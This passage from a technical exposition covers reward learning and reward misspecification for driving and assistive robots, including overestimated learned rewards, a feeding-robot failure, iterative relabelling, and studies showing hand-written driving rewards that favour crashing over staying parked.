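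A planner still has to act when many rewards remain possible. Lazzati and Metelli distinguish methods that pick any reward in the set, methods that minimise the worst possible loss, and methods that average over the set. In the lorry example, the demonstration and labels put *c* between −2 and −3/4. Overtaking with one and a half seconds too close is then worth between 2 and 3.9, compared with 3 for waiting. Overtaking could be worth up to 1 point less than waiting, and waiting up to 0.9 less than overtaking, so a planner that minimises the worst possible loss waits. A planner that averages evenly over the range also waits, but one that picks any reward that fits may do either. Lazzati and Metelli also show that treating all rewards in a range as equally likely can make some policies more likely than others, so averaging is not entirely neutral.

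### Beyond the labelled drives

A planner that maximises a learned reward tends to reach states where the reward is overestimated, and these are mostly outside the range of the labelled drives. Suppose the learned reward is based on the car's sideways position instead of its time outside the lane. In the only labelled drive that left the lane, the car moved onto the shoulder. A reward that rises steadily with distance from the shoulder therefore helps to explain the labels, but a planner maximising it would steer the car into the central barrier.

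Tien and colleagues found almost exactly this error in the feeding task. Nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front, and the learner came to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of bringing it closer to the mouth. The trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The table gives results from a favourable setting, in which the learner had all the relevant features and 52,326 error-free comparisons for each task.

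| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success when trained on the true reward | Success when trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the good one, so poor policy training did not cause the failures. Accuracy in the second column was still high because the test comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the training data, so a learned reward can pass this standard check and still be useless for planning.

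A policy can leave the labelled range even if it isn't searching for high rewards. As Guan and colleagues explain, a policy that imitates an expert may make a small error, reach a state that is rare in its data, and then make larger errors there.

One remedy is to let the planner drive in a simulator, label the results, refit the reward and repeat. In the barrier example, labelling the planner's new highest-scoring drive as bad shows that more distance from the shoulder is not always better. The judge can then focus on errors that affect the car's behaviour, and the planner's own drives come into the labelled range. But the error bound for scored drives holds only if the truly best policy is in that range too, and if the planner never tries good manoeuvres, this method won't produce labels for them.

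The evidence that fresh labels help is mixed. In each round, Tien and colleagues took ten new runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and continued training both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds the learned reward predicted comparisons well, but the policies still performed poorly. Penalising the policy for straying from the original data made things worse. In driving, however, Liu and colleagues' planner improved over four rounds of fresh takeovers in simulation. Their program supplied a better action each time it flagged a bad one, which may explain part of the difference. Fresh labels are probably necessary when a planner optimises a learned reward, but a few rounds of them may not be enough.

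### Whether hand-written rewards do better

These difficulties matter more because it is also hard to write a driving objective by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), and studied ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the reward for two simple drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards were higher for the crash.

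With a collision penalty of 30, a car that crashes halfway through a ten-kilometre trip scores higher than a parked car. It has already earned 50 points for progress, so it finishes with 20, while the parked car has 0. It is easy to set the penalty this low by mistake because 30 looks severe in the lorry example, where the largest possible gain is 6.

The two rewards that passed that test failed a stricter one. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before it would score higher by staying parked, and compared that rate with accident rates for human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would still score higher by driving.

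In the lorry example, if people would accept one collision in 500,000 kilometres, the collision penalty must equal the reward for driving that far, which is five million points. Good and bad labels would hardly help to find this number. If waiting is acceptable and an overtake that ended in a crash is labelled bad, we learn only that the penalty is more than half a point. Rankings of outcomes wouldn't help much either, even from a consistent judge, because they don't show how much risk of a worse outcome is acceptable for the chance of a better one. The judge would have to assess risks, for example by saying whether an overtake is acceptable if it goes wrong once in 100,000 times. Few people can answer that reliably, so it may be better to use accident statistics or set a separate limit on risk.

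More recent formulas do better on the crash test. Under the NAVSIM formula, a collision scores 0, and a parked car can score 58 for comfort and keeping clear of others. But a perfect drive scores 100, so a planner that maximised the average score would still choose an otherwise perfect drive with a 41% chance of a collision in each scene over staying parked.

The older rewards are partly excusable. One of these rewards came from a racing game. Researchers also keep the collision penalty low because a very large one can teach a beginner policy never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They found that at least 13 of the 19 rewards encouraged some way of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of measuring only the results. Unlike potential-based shaping, such additions can change which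 policy is best. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers still paid too little attention to designing driving rewards.

Written and learned rewards also differ less than they seem to. The researchers behind eight of the publications told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the resulting policy drove satisfactorily. They judged drives as good or bad and changed the weights in response, but they did not record the judgements or use a stated model to interpret them.

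Anyone can check a short hand-written reward with a little arithmetic. Knox and colleagues recommend the same checks for learned rewards, because they know of no way to evaluate one fully without the true objective. In the lorry example, the judge's scores determined the weights (1, −1.5, −2) exactly, but these weights fail the crash test. None of the four scored drives included a collision, so the learned reward has no penalty for one.
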